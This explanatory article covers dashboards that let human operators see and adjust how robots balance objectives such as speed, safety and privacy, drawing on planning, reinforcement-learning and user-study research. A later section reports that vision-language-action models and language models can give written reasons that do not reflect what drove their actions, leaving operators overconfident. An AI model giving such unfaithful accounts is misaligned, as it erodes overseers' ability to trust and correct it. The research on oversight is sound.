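# Dashboards that show human operators the value trade-offs in a robot's decisions

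## What these dashboards show, and to whom

A trade-off dashboard is a screen that shows the person in charge of a robot how it balances conflicting aims, such as speed and safety, and lets them change that balance. For example, a robot delivering a parcel in an office building might have to choose between a quick, direct route that runs past private rooms and through clutter, and a slower one that disturbs fewer people and carries a lower risk of collision. Its choice depends on numbers in its software that the people in the building, and often the person supervising the robot, have never seen.

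Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) describe such a robot in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.) The robot has a map that marks each area as public, semi-private or private and records how dense the obstacles are along each stretch. It can drive at full or half speed. When it drives at full speed among obstacles, its probability of hitting one depends on how dense they are.

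An *objective* is one thing the robot tries to achieve or avoid, expressed as a number, such as travel time in minutes, the expected number of collisions, or a penalty for driving through private areas. The dashboard is for the *operator*, the person who supervises one or more robots and can intervene. The operator is distinct from the designers, who chose the objectives before the robot arrived, and the bystanders, who work in the rooms it drives past.

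Strictly, the robot computes a *policy*, a rule that gives it an action for every situation it might meet. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar delivery problem, in which a situation is a location plus a speed, and an action either changes the speed or moves the robot to a neighbouring location. Because the outcome of an action is uncertain, a policy is not a single line on a map, and the numbers that go with it are averages over what might happen. To get the expected number of collisions, for example, the planner (the part of the software that chooses the policy) adds the number expected during the next action to the number expected afterwards, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. If a display gives this number as 0.8, ten such deliveries would result in eight collisions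 on average.

Some policies can be ruled out without setting priorities. If a third route is slower than the long one and just as cluttered and intrusive, nobody has a reason to take it. An option is *Pareto optimal* when no other available option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The direct route and the long route are both Pareto optimal, since each is better than the other on some objective. To choose between them, the robot needs some statement of what matters more.

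### The weighted sum

Designers often supply that statement as a weighted sum:

C = k1·c1 + k2·c2 + k3·c3 + …

Here c1, c2 and c3 are the minutes, collisions and intrusions that an option would involve, and each k is a *weight*, which sets how much that objective counts relative to the others. C is the option's total cost, the sum of each amount multiplied by its weight. The robot takes the policy with the lowest expected total. As long as every weight is above zero, that policy is always Pareto optimal, because a rival that was no worse on any objective and better on at least one would have a lower total. The weights therefore only determine which Pareto-optimal policy the robot takes.

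A weight can be read as an exchange rate between objectives. Sukkerd and colleagues stated weights this way when they tested their explanations on volunteers, for instance as one dollar per second of travel time. Such rates can also be inferred from the robot's choices. In one of their illustrations, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. If the routes don't otherwise differ, one expected collision must count for more than twelve and a half minutes of delay. An operator might find that rate sensible or absurd, but would be unlikely to guess it from watching the robot drive.

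A weighted sum can give surprising results even with two routes and three objectives. In an example from Wohlrab and colleagues, the shorter route has a travel cost of 3.41, a collision cost of 1 and an intrusiveness cost of 3. The longer route costs 4, 2 and 0. Unlike in the first building, the unintrusive route is also the more cluttered one. To put the objectives on a common scale, they divide each cost by the higher of the two routes' costs for that objective and subtract the result from 1, so that 0 is the worst score and 1 means no cost. The shorter route then scores 0.147 for time, 0.5 for collisions and 0 for intrusiveness, and the longer route scores 0, 0 and 1. The method is still the same weighted sum, except that the higher total now wins.

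| Weight on time | Weight on collisions | Weight on intrusiveness | Total, shorter route | Total, longer route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0 | shorter |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.323 | 0 | shorter |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.215 | 0.333 | longer |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.5 | longer |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | longer |

In the row with equal weights, the robot takes the longer route even though the shorter one is better on two of the three objectives. This happens because of how the objectives are scaled. The shorter route saves only about 15 percent of the travel time and scores 0.147 for this, while the routes' intrusiveness scores differ by the full scale, from 0 to 1. Equal weights do not give the objectives equal influence, although an operator looking at three sliders could easily assume that they do.

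### Three things called "value"

Writers on robots use the word "value" to mean three different things: a *measured quality*, such as travel time; a *human value*, such as privacy, which people care about and disagree about; and a *computed score*, a number the robot calculates on a scale that a designer made up.

An observer can time a robot's trip and count its collisions, but no instrument measures intrusiveness. Wohlrab and colleagues add 1 point for every semi-private location the robot enters and 2 for every private one. These scores are reasonable, but only the designer's judgement makes a private office exactly twice as bad as a semi-private one, and a total of 4 could mean two private offices or four semi-private ones. Sukkerd and colleagues concede that an expected sum of such scores has no well-defined meaning. They propose showing the operator a tally instead, for example that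 the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. This improves the display, but the planner still adds up the scores to pick a route, so the operator sees distinctions that are lost in the planner's total.

It is mostly the labels that make a score look like a human value. In a slide deck, *Software-Enabled Solutions for Human-on-the-Loop Autonomous Systems*, Wohlrab presents the same kind of route problem with the objectives named travel time, safety and privacy. The sample weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the slide describes the last two as "rather unimportant". The "privacy" score still depends on which kinds of rooms lie along the route. It does not reflect whether the robot carries a camera, who can see the footage, or whether anyone is in the room, so a robot that recorded every conversation in a public lobby would get a perfect score.

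"Safety" is also narrower than it sounds. The robot in Sukkerd and colleagues' example avoids collisions for its own safety, and its objective only counts collisions, regardless of how badly one might hurt someone.

A dashboard shows measured qualities and computed scores, which are easy to read as human values. They are somewhat useful as a guide to those values, since fewer trips past private offices probably mean less intrusion for most robots on most days. But an operator who raises "privacy" to its maximum has only asked for a route with fewer private rooms.

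### Why operators got a say

The idea of letting operators see and change the weights grew out of work on unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Engineers hoped that one person could supervise several vehicles at once, which requires software to plan the routes and assign the tasks. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) observed that such planners typically considered only the variables their designers had thought of, with weights the designers had set. Operators did not know how the planner had arrived at its plan, and the weights stayed the same when the mission's priorities changed. Participants in earlier experiments had complained that the plans did not match their own goals. Clare and colleagues proposed letting operators change the weights during the mission, and then tested this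 in a simulator.

More than a decade later, Wohlrab lists nearly the same two problems: autonomous systems often do not let anyone change priorities while the system is running, and their trade-offs tend to be opaque. Better design in advance would not remove the difficulty. Sukkerd and colleagues argue that some mismatch between a robot's objectives and a user's preferences is inevitable, because preferences shift with time and context and methods for learning them have limits.

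A *trade-off display* addresses opacity by showing how the robot balanced its objectives. A *trade-off control*, such as a slider, addresses fixed weights by letting the operator change that balance. A dashboard, as the term is used here, has both, but many systems have only one. For example, the explanations of Sukkerd and colleagues can help a person see that the robot's plan is the wrong one, but they provide no way to correct it. With a slider and no display, the operator sets a number without knowing what it will do. Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson (2024) combine a display and a control in OBJUST, a framework described in *What Impact Do My Preferences Have?*. People state their preferences for a robot's mission and get visual and textual explanations of the resulting plans. They report that the explanations helped people understand the impact of their preferences, but the study had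 only 7 participants, so this is an early indication at best.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success in a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a simulated test that month in which the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks, and all nine models tested steered around packages in a warehouse without a fault. The models in this test controlled the robot by writing code, so the balance between speed and care may not be stored as a weight that an operator could look up.

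### Four links between the screen and the robot

A dashboard gives its operator control only if its display is accurate, its controls express what the operator wants, the robot follows those controls, and the operator notices when something is wrong.

An honestly programmed display can still be wrong, because its figures for an office route are predictions based on the robot's map. If someone stacked boxes in the long corridor this morning and the map does not include them, the expected number of collisions is wrong.

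The control may not capture what the operator wants, even when every figure is right. Realistic planning problems may have hundreds of thousands of possible states, and Wohlrab and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for people to verify that a weighted sum captures their needs. Clare and colleagues also cite earlier work in which operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought less about numerical optimisation than about their overall goals. For example, an operator in the office building may want the robot to keep away from one particular meeting until noon, but a slider for intrusiveness can't express this because it treats all private rooms alike at all hours.

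The robot then has to respond to the new setting. The two-route example shows how a slider can seem broken even when the software works correctly. Suppose the sum leaves out collisions and divides the weight between travel time and intrusiveness. By the figures in the table, the operator can raise the weight on travel time from 0 to about 0.87 before the robot switches from the longer route to the shorter one. The planner is following the sum, since it has only two routes to choose from, but an operator who moved the slider from 0.2 to 0.8 and saw the robot take the same route could reasonably conclude that the slider was broken. An operator who sees no change may also make the opposite mistake and assume that the robot has taken the new setting into account when it has not.

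This relies heavily on the operator's alertness. People who cannot tell how a planner reached its solution, or whether the solution is any good, are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Clare and colleagues warn of this especially when time is short, and say it can lead to complacency and a loss of *situation awareness*, the operator's knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next. A person with several vehicles to watch and a few seconds for each decision may approve a bad plan even when the screen shows all the figures needed to reject it.

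Operators need both an accurate display and controls that change the robot's behavior. An operator with an accurate display but a slider that the robot ignores can see the trade-offs but not change them. If the slider works but the display is false, the operator does influence the robot, but on the basis of wrong information. Operators may feel fully in charge in either case, so asking them how much control they feel they have cannot establish how much they actually have.

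## Displays that explain why the robot chose one compromise

An operator using a trade-off display needs to judge whether the robot's plan is the right one. If the screen shows only a travel time of five minutes and 0.2 expected collisions, the operator can't tell whether the robot could have done better. A *contrastive explanation* gives the operator a comparison by stating why the robot chose this plan over a named alternative.

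People tend to ask for comparisons. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people animations of three plans, including one for delivering packages by truck and plane, and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 89.9 percent were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. For two of the plans, participants had to ask about specific decisions, which encourages such questions. But for the third plan, which had no such restriction, 65 of 67 questions were still "why" questions.

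### From weights to a sentence

Sukkerd and colleagues' method produces contrastive explanations for the delivery robot from the same model that the planner uses. The designer first writes formulas that tie each objective to features on the robot's map that a user would recognise, such as distances and private areas. The designer also gives each objective an everyday name, so the software can print "travel time" instead of a variable name. This takes some work, and the software cannot explain anything the designer left out.

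The planner then computes the policy with the lowest weighted cost and records what it expects that policy to score on each objective.

Next, the software looks for alternatives. It takes one objective at a time and searches for a plan that improves it by a set amount. Suppose the robot's plan takes five minutes and the set amount is one minute. The software solves the planning problem again with two changes: the new plan must take no more than four minutes, and the weight on travel time shrinks to almost nothing. In symbols, if the original plan scores Dᵢ on objective i and the set amount is δᵢ, the planner minimises

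k₁·c₁ + k₂·c₂ + … + kᵢ′·cᵢ, subject to cᵢ ≤ Dᵢ − δᵢ

where kᵢ′ is the shrunken weight and the other weights stay as they were. The limit forces the improvement, and the other weights make the planner buy it as cheaply as possible. The alternative is therefore Pareto optimal, so the operator compares the robot's plan with a serious rival and not with one that nobody would want.

If the set amount is tiny, the planner may find an alternative so close to the original plan that it teaches the operator little. There may also be no plan that achieves a large amount. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner fall short of the set amount at a penalty, provided that the alternative still beats the original plan on that objective. They leave open how to choose the amount and the penalty, so the designer has to set both, and these settings affect which alternatives the operator sees.

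Finally, the software fills in a sentence template with what the robot could gain, the alternative plan that would achieve this, and what the robot would lose on other objectives. The template ends with the conclusion that the gain is not worth the loss. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a slide deck by Garlan (2021), gives an example. The robot plans a five-minute route that is somewhat intrusive and has 0.2 expected collisions. Another route would take four minutes, but it would be very intrusive and double the expected collisions to 0.4, so the robot keeps to the slower one. When no plan can improve an objective, the software reports that the current value is already the best possible.

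The useful part of the text is the specific trade-off, which the operator can accept or reject. Saving one minute would add 0.2 collisions and more intrusion. The robot's refusal to make that trade adds no new facts because it follows from the weights, and the text doesn't explain the weights.

The sentence also leaves out why the quick route is riskier. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations from causal ones. If a delivery takes longer with a different truck, a descriptive explanation is that this truck has to take a longer route, and a causal one is that it is too heavy for the bridge. Software can search for causes by removing conditions from the planning problem until both plans are equally good. In the office building, such a search might show that clutter in one corridor causes the difference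 in collisions, and the operator could then have the corridor cleared.

### How much the explanation helped

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 7 who gave invalid answers, and the remaining 99 each judged three plans. Every participant saw the robot's route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

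Participants judged whether the plan was the best available for the priorities the experimenters had given them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. In half of the scenarios, the planner had used the same priorities. In the rest, it had used different ones and produced a plan that was not the best available, which Sukkerd and colleagues call a misaligned plan.

With the explanations, the odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right three times out of four has odds of 3. Sukkerd and colleagues describe the result as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which treats odds as probabilities. A person who is right 44 percent of the time cannot become 3.8 times as likely to be right, because that would be a probability of 167 percent.

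The published coefficients make it possible to work out the probabilities. They come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up effects on the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = 0.75 + 1.34 (with an explanation) − 1.01 (if the plan is misaligned)

For a misaligned plan without an explanation, the log-odds are 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26. The odds are e^(−0.26), or 0.77, and the probability is 0.77 / 1.77, or about 44 percent. Adding 1.34 for the explanation raises the log-odds to 1.08, the odds to 2.94 and the probability to about 75 percent.

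| Priorities behind the plan | Explanation | Odds of a correct judgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's | No | 2.12 | 68% |
| The participant's | Yes | 8.08 | 89% |
| Different ones | No | 0.77 | 44% |
| Different ones | Yes | 2.94 | 75% |

These figures are for a typical participant and a typical question. They are also based on the assumption that explanations help equally with both kinds of plan. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference in how much explanations helped with each kind, so they left it out of their model.

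Misaligned plans matter most for oversight because they are the ones an operator should stop. Without an explanation, a typical participant did slightly worse than chance at recognising them. Garlan attributes this to a tendency to agree with the robot, which resembles automation bias. Participants did much better with the explanation, but a typical participant would still have approved one misaligned plan in four.

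Participants' confidence did not indicate when they were making these mistakes. Without explanations, it averaged 2.83 out of 4 on plans that matched their priorities and was only 0.01 lower on misaligned plans. Explanations raised it by 0.42, and the increase was at least partly justified. Sukkerd and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to +4, with confident mistakes scoring lowest. Based on their coefficients, the average score on misaligned plans rose from −0.24 without an explanation to 1.48 with one.

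The experiment made the task easier than an operator's in one important way, because it stated participants' preferences in dollars. Suppose a participant's priorities were $1 per second of travel and $100 per expected collision. In Garlan's example, the faster route would save $60 and add $20 in collisions, so it would be the better choice unless the extra intrusion cost more than $40. Participants could use a calculator for such sums. Those without explanations had no figures for the alternatives, so they could not make this comparison. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing rival plans and their figures, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the sentence justifying the choice.

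Operators have rarely decided how much one goal is worth relative to another. Someone who has never considered how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision may find it harder to disagree with an on-screen statement that a trade is not worth making. A dashboard such as OBJUST, where people state their own preferences, at least makes them think about this first.

Asking people to judge a robot's plans is a much better test of an explanation than asking whether they liked it. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, had 100 people rate their own understanding of and trust in several explanations of a robot's route. People gave lower ratings on both when the explanation named only the decisions that mattered than when it listed every move, even though the full list gave no reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest that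 the longer list only seemed better supported. Ratings like these could lead a designer to add text that does not help anyone spot a bad plan.

### Goals that exclude each other

Some displays don't use weights. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, treat each thing the operator wants as a goal that a plan either meets or misses. Before the operator asks anything, the software finds every set of goals that no plan can meet together but that becomes achievable if the operator drops any one of them.

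In the office building, the operator might want the robot to arrive by ten, stay out of private areas, and drive at half speed near obstacles. The robot may be able to do any two of these but not all three. If the current plan goes through private areas, the operator can ask why, and the software shows that avoiding them would mean giving up either the deadline or the half speed. If the robot could avoid them without giving up any goal the operator has insisted on, the software reports this instead. The operator then selects a new set of goals and gets a new plan.

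These answers are stronger than a comparison with one alternative, because they cover every plan the model allows. They are also cruder, because arriving one minute late and arriving an hour late both count as missing the deadline. The operator therefore cannot see that accepting a slightly later arrival would solve the problem.

Eifler and colleagues tested this with 40 people in each of three settings: trucks with limited fuel, a parent's afternoon of errands, and a rover collecting data on Mars. Half of the people in each setting could ask questions. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. The planner did not use the points, so participants had to find the most valuable combination of goals themselves.

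The explanations helped most with the errands. In the truck task, the group with explanations led only after the first 12 minutes. In the rover task, it led only until about minute 21, and both groups eventually reached around 80 percent of the maximum. People who asked more questions tended to score higher in all three settings, but the correlations were weak (about 0.3) and not statistically significant. Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at 5.5 or more out of 7 on average.

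The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the explanations. Eifler and colleagues excluded 11 of the 50 people who could ask questions, because those 11 never asked any. They excluded only 2 of the 36 people in the other group, for not completing the task properly. People who never ask questions may be less motivated in general, and the other group kept its less motivated members. The exclusions also leave out a realistic case, since an operator who never opens the explanations would still be supervising the robot.

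When Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know, seven mentioned conflicts between goals and thirteen mentioned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came. A list of conflicts is hard to judge without knowing what the model allows.

### One bar for each objective

The displays described so far need a planner with an explicit model. Many robots instead use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Such a robot, or *agent*, learns to predict the total future reward for each action it could take and picks the action with the highest prediction. That total combines all the objectives, so it does not show which of them determined the choice.

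*Reward decomposition* splits the prediction. The agent learns a separate prediction for each objective, and their sum is the total it uses to choose:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and each Q on the right is the future reward the agent expects from one objective. The display shows these expected rewards as bars, so an operator can compare two actions objective by objective. The bars explain one action at a time, whereas Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans.

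*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot that picks up blocks. A blue cube scores 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, a total of 1.073. A red cube scores 0.017 and 0.745, a total of 0.762. The robot picks the blue cube even though the red one is better on shape. The same work used ChatGPT to turn the figures into sentences. When asked why the robot preferred the blue cube to the red one, ChatGPT answered that the blue cube had a higher value for colour. This was true, but it hid the trade-off by leaving out the red cube's advantage on shape. The template of Sukkerd and colleagues avoids this because it always has a slot for what the chosen option gives up.

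In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, predicted its next target at 14 points, and then described how it made decisions. One group saw the bars, one saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, one saw both, and one saw neither. People who saw the bars described the agent significantly better than those who did not, but only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

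No display consistently helped people predict the agent's moves, and at three of the 14 points the people with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. An operator supervising several robots would have far less than the eight minutes that participants had for most decisions.

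Bars show an agent's expected rewards but not what its actions would lead to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, therefore combined them with a display of an alternative path. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway, each with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The display showed where the car went and where it would have gone in the next seven steps after its second-best action. Participants then ranked each agent's priorities. In two studies, people who saw both the bars and the alternative path did better than people who saw only one of them. This task is quite close to an operator's, which is to infer a robot's priorities from its choices, but the researchers tested it only on the motorway.

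### When the robot's estimates are wrong

All of these displays repeat the robot's own estimates, so if boxes are missing from its map, both the figures and the explanation will be wrong. In Garlan's example, suppose the missing boxes mean that the slower route has 0.5 expected collisions, not the 0.2 the robot estimated, while the faster route has 0.4. The display would then say the robot chose the slower route because it is safer, when it is actually more dangerous. The operator would see no inconsistency on the screen, because the plan and the explanation use the same wrong estimate.

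In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment, the figures on the screen were correct by design, and the misaligned plans came from different weights. The 75 percent success rate therefore applies to plans with the wrong priorities and does not show how well people would spot plans based on wrong facts.

A display can sometimes expose an error in the robot's estimates. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even for many actions that attacked an enemy. It had learned its predictions while trying out random moves, some of which hit friendly targets, and the predictions still included these accidents after the random moves had stopped. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. But roughly half of the 124 participants had seen the bars, and most of them missed the error. It was also unusually easy to see,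 because a penalty for harming friends looks odd next to an attack on an enemy, whereas a collision estimate of 0.2 that should be 0.5 looks normal.

Krarup and colleagues assume that the planner's model may be wrong. Their system turns the operator's question into a constraint, such as "use the other corridor", and the planner solves the problem again and shows both plans. An operator who knows there are boxes in the planned corridor can try a better route this way, and may eventually reject every plan the planner offers. But the figures for the new plan come from the same model, so the comparison may still favour the wrong route.

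An explanation can correctly show why the robot chose a plan even if it contains errors about the building. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually drove the decision. The explanations of Sukkerd and colleagues are faithful because the template uses the same weights and estimates that were used to select the plan. Reward bars are also faithful, because the agent acts on their sum. For many newer robots, explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

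### Robots that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images, and often a written instruction, and outputs movements. Some of these models write a short piece of reasoning before they act, for example that a pedestrian is crossing and the car should slow down. This text may explain little about the movement, because the network can also use the images directly when it computes the movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap".

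The most direct way to test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movement is to change the text and see whether the movement changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They rewrote the decision in each model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, to exclude changes caused by wording alone. The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5, where the path moved only 19 percent as much as when they blanked out the cameras. In another model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than the paraphrase.

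Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The measure is somewhat crude, since a car that nudges left around a parked truck may still finish to the right if the road bends that way. But by the same measure, the text of a third model, AutoVLA, matched its path in 187 of 202 scenes on one of the two datasets.

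AutoVLA's stated reasoning matched the car's path but did little to steer it. Deleting the reasoning altogether changed the path more than any change to its content did. The reasoning and the path may have matched because both followed from the driving instruction that the model also receives. An operator who watched AutoVLA for a week would probably come to trust its stated reasons, and would have no way of knowing that they had little effect on where the car went.

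Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They check each link in a driving model's output, from the scene to the description, the justification, the stated manoeuvre and the path. A faithful model must pass every check, but a model that passes them all may still have chosen its path in another way and produced the text as an after-the-fact justification. Compared with training on driving accuracy alone, training a model to pass these checks raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43 to 61 percent but made its paths about 4 percent less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the labels for this training and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges consistency.

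Foutter and colleagues then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. The best model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only 7.6 percent of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6 percent. None of the models had seen artificial images in training, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

Other experiments show that written reasoning can influence a robot's actions in at least some situations. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a second model to detect faulty reasoning as a robot wrote it and steer the text to be more accurate. With Alpamayo-1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 76 to 90 percent, and the collision rate on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. The car also slowed down more in total after statements about braking, but the reported slowdown averages only a few millimetres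 per second over some 6,000 such statements, so the drop in collisions is better evidence.

The same method did not help a robot arm. Correcting the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, the model controlling the arm, left its success rate at about 78 percent. Before the correction, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in only 9 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 15 percent, and stayed still in the rest. Some of these mismatches are harmless, since the model may mention a grasp well before the arm reaches the object. But in a separate test, the arm succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts when Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with gibberish, and in 86 when the model used its own reasoning.

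*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a very different result for the same model. The robot received a corrupted instruction that named the wrong object, but its reasoning came from the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. Only language determined the goal in these tasks, so the robot could not infer it from the scene. The two results are compatible if the reasoning text helps determine which object the arm reaches for but has little influence on when the gripper closes. A display of that text would then indicate the robot's target fairly well but its next movement poorly.

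None of these experiments asked a robot to explain a compromise between objectives. A sentence about slowing down for a pedestrian mentions one consideration, but not how much delay the robot would accept for how much safety. A designer could ask a language model to write out the full trade-off, but the result might sound right without being accurate. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that language models can give plausible but unfaithful explanations of their answers, and warns that these can make users overconfident.

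*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers generally helped other models predict what the explaining models would do next. But about 7 percent of the explanations from leading models, and about 15 percent from small ones, led all the predicting models to the wrong prediction. An operator could not tell from the screen which explanations were misleading.

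## Controls for setting the compromise

An operator who disagrees with the robot's compromise needs a way to change it. The most familiar control is a set of sliders, one for each objective. To turn slider positions into a route, the software must put the objectives on a common scale, express the operator's wishes as numbers, and apply a rule that selects one route. Designers have handled these steps differently, and their choices affect the route.

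### From a mix of adverbs to a path

*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes a control for a robot that has to cross a town where enemies may be watching. The adverbs come from commands such as "go quickly and safely". "Quickly" means taking a short path, "stealthily" means staying out of the enemies' sight, and "safely" means keeping away from obstacles. A planner computes a set of Pareto optimal paths and draws them in grey on a map. The operator then mixes the three adverbs like colours on a palette, and the map highlights the path that best fits the mix.

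The objectives come in different units, so the software first converts each path's cost on each objective into a score:

score = (highest cost − this path's cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

On each objective, the best path in the set scores 1 and the worst scores 0. This makes the objectives comparable, but it hides how much the paths differ. If the shortest path is 100 metres long and the longest is 110, the longest scores 0 for quickness, just as it would if it were a kilometre long.

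The operator's mix becomes a list of proportions, or vector. Half quickly and half safely is h = (0.5, 0, 0.5), with stealth in the middle. Each path also has a vector, p, made up of its three scores. The software treats both as arrows and picks the path whose arrow points most nearly the same way as the operator's. It measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (h · p) / (|h| |p|)

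The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the half-and-half mix, a path that scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.7) has a cosine of 0.99, and one that scores (1, 0.3, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.80. The software therefore highlights the first path, even though the second is quicker.

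Shaikh and Goodrich tried four matching rules. Of the three that gave the same results, they kept the cosine because it was the simplest. They rejected the fourth, which picks the path whose scores are numerically closest to the mix, because its choices looked worse to them.

The cosine rule can also choose a slower path when the operator asks only for speed. Suppose the quickest path scores (1, 0.5, 0.5) and a slightly slower one scores (0.9, 0, 0.6). If the operator asks for 100 percent quickly, the cosines are 0.82 and 0.83, so the robot takes the slower path under the published formula. This happens because the quickest path is also fairly stealthy and safe, which turns its score vector away from pure quickness. It cannot happen with only two objectives, because the quickest Pareto optimal path then always scores 0 on the other one.

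### Palette, sliders, prism and waypoints

Shaikh and Goodrich built three ways of entering a mix, and a fourth control that does without one.

On the *palette*, the operator drags coloured dots, which stand for goals such as "quickly" and "safely", into a blank area. Dragging each of these two onto the same spot once gives an even mix, and dragging "quickly" there again makes the mix two thirds "quickly" and one third "safely". Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, point out that earlier mixes stay on the screen, so the operator can go back and compare them. Sliders don't keep earlier mixes, but the operator can watch the path change while moving them.

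The three sliders always add up to 100. If they are set to 33, 33 and 34 and the operator moves the last one to 60, the other two drop to 20 each. This shows that more of one thing means less of another, but it also changes settings the operator did not touch.

The *prism* is a coloured triangle with one adverb at each corner. The operator moves the mouse inside it to find paths. It only works with three objectives.

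With *waypoints*, the operator draws a path by clicking on the map, and graphs show how that path compares with the best and worst computed paths on each objective. This is the only one of the four controls that lets the operator specify places, so only it could keep a robot away from a particular meeting room.

Shaikh and Goodrich tested all four on 24 people, 23 of them university students. After a 19-minute video and some practice, participants read commands, such as a request for a quick and safe path, then selected a path and typed its number. The hard tasks had more obstacles and always involved more than one objective.

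| Control | Accuracy | Time to answer | Workload | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palette | at least 90% | shortest, with sliders | lowest, with sliders | 1st |
| Sliders | at least 90% | shortest, with palette | lowest, with palette | 2nd |
| Prism | at least 90% | longer | higher | 3rd |
| Waypoints | significantly lower | longest | highest | 4th |

Accuracy here is the cosine between the mix that the command called for and the mix that the participant chose, so 90 percent does not mean that participants got nine tasks in ten right. The measure is generous. If the command called for equal parts quickly and safely, someone who chose 70 percent quickly and 30 percent safely would score 93 percent, and someone who left the control at its starting point, an even mix of all three adverbs, would still score 82 percent. The result shows that people could get roughly the right mix with any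 of the three controls.

Participants ranked the palette as easier and much less time-consuming than the sliders, but their answer times with the two controls did not differ significantly. The prism was harder to use, and Shaikh and Goodrich suggest that people did not know where in the triangle to click. Waypoints did worst, probably because participants had to plan the path as well as choose the compromise.

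The researchers assigned participants their preferences, as Sukkerd and colleagues did in their experiment. The study therefore shows that people can enter a compromise someone has described to them, but not that they can work out the right one.

### The OBJUST dashboard

OBJUST, the framework in *What Impact Do My Preferences Have?*, helps the operator set weights with sliders that compare two objectives at a time. The operator indicates how much more travel time matters than privacy, then how much more privacy matters than safety, and so on. The software uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process to convert these comparisons into weights that add up to 1. If time matters twice as much as privacy and four times as much as safety, and privacy matters twice as much as safety, the weights are 4/7 for time, 2/7 for privacy and 1/7 for safety.

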